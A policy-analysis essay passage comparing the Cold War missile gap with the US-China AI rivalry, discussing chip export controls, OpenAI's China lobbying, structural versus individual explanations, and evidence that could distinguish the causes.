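A mistaken belief has driven a real arms build-up before. In the late 1950s, many American experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had tested one and launched Sputnik in 1957, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he did not have. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024), John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the gap.

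American intelligence concluded in 1961 that the Soviets had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) takes these figures from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser who had believed in the missile gap and came to regret his part in the build-up. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but other officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years.

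Kennedy's officials learned early on that the missile gap did not exist, but they still deployed about 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. It had other reasons for the buildup, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the false belief in a gap had helped start the competition, which continued after American officials learned the truth.

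The comparison with AI fits only in part. Americans overestimated what the Soviets had, whereas anyone can test China's public models and find that they are close behind. The uncertainty is about what China's leaders want, which cannot be observed directly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) treats the United States and China as roughly equal in capability, but also finds that military spending on AI does not fit the pattern expected in an arms race. Private companies pay for most AI development, and they would probably do much of it even without Chinese competition.

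AI may be worse in another respect. According to the Bulletin article, software is harder to verify than traditional weapons, and a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. A rival might then spend heavily to match a capability that does not exist.

The article also describes a more forgivable error. Many scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article still finds that the scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew. Similarly, if China turns out never to have been racing, that alone will not show that American officials were careless or dishonest.

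### How people and circumstances affect each other

On these tests, the older rivalry best explains why Washington was ready to restrict China, and the influence of a small group of officials best explains the timing of its ban on AI chip exports. Both can be true, since advocates may have succeeded because circumstances made their claims believable.

OpenAI's lobbying is a rough test of this. Sam Altman warned of a Chinese AGI project in 2017, but this apparently won the company no government money. Officials were much more receptive when OpenAI invoked China in 2025. By then, relations between the two countries were worse, Chinese models were good, and OpenAI was famous. Because these all changed together, the comparison cannot show which mattered most, but it suggests that the advocate's skill was not enough on its own.

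People can also change the circumstances that later leaders face. Biden's chip controls made Beijing wary of American suppliers, so when Trump reversed the policy on the H200, he could not restore the old trade by himself.

A risk can become more structural over time. Different officials in 2021 might have written a much narrower rule, and China might have gone on buying most of its AI chips from Nvidia. Replacing the officials of 2026 would change less, because both governments have since adjusted to the controls. Wendt's theory allows for this, since he thought the structure states face comes from what they have done to each other. Realists can accept it too, but would add that China's size made some conflict likely whoever was in office.

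### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several things could happen, or come to light, that would make the causes clearer:

- The United States and China might settle their disputes over trade and Taiwan while AI kept improving. If they then stopped restricting each other's AI, the older rivalry was probably the main cause. If the restrictions stayed, AI's own properties would look more important.
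- An ally might build one of the world's best models. If Washington responded by limiting that country's access to chips, it would be strong evidence that the technology is frightening in itself.
- Internal American records from 2021 and 2022 could show whether officials were thinking about AGI, weapons or China's growth in general. They might also show whether senior officials would have imposed similar controls without the small group that designed them.
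- Congress might make all American developers slow down together. If companies then stopped invoking China and politicians soon did too, that would support the company explanation.
- China might begin an open race to superintelligence. Its timing alone would not reveal the cause, because AI progress, American restrictions and race talk have all increased together. Records of how its leaders reached the decision could show whether they were reacting to American words and controls, to the technology, or to ambitions they already had.
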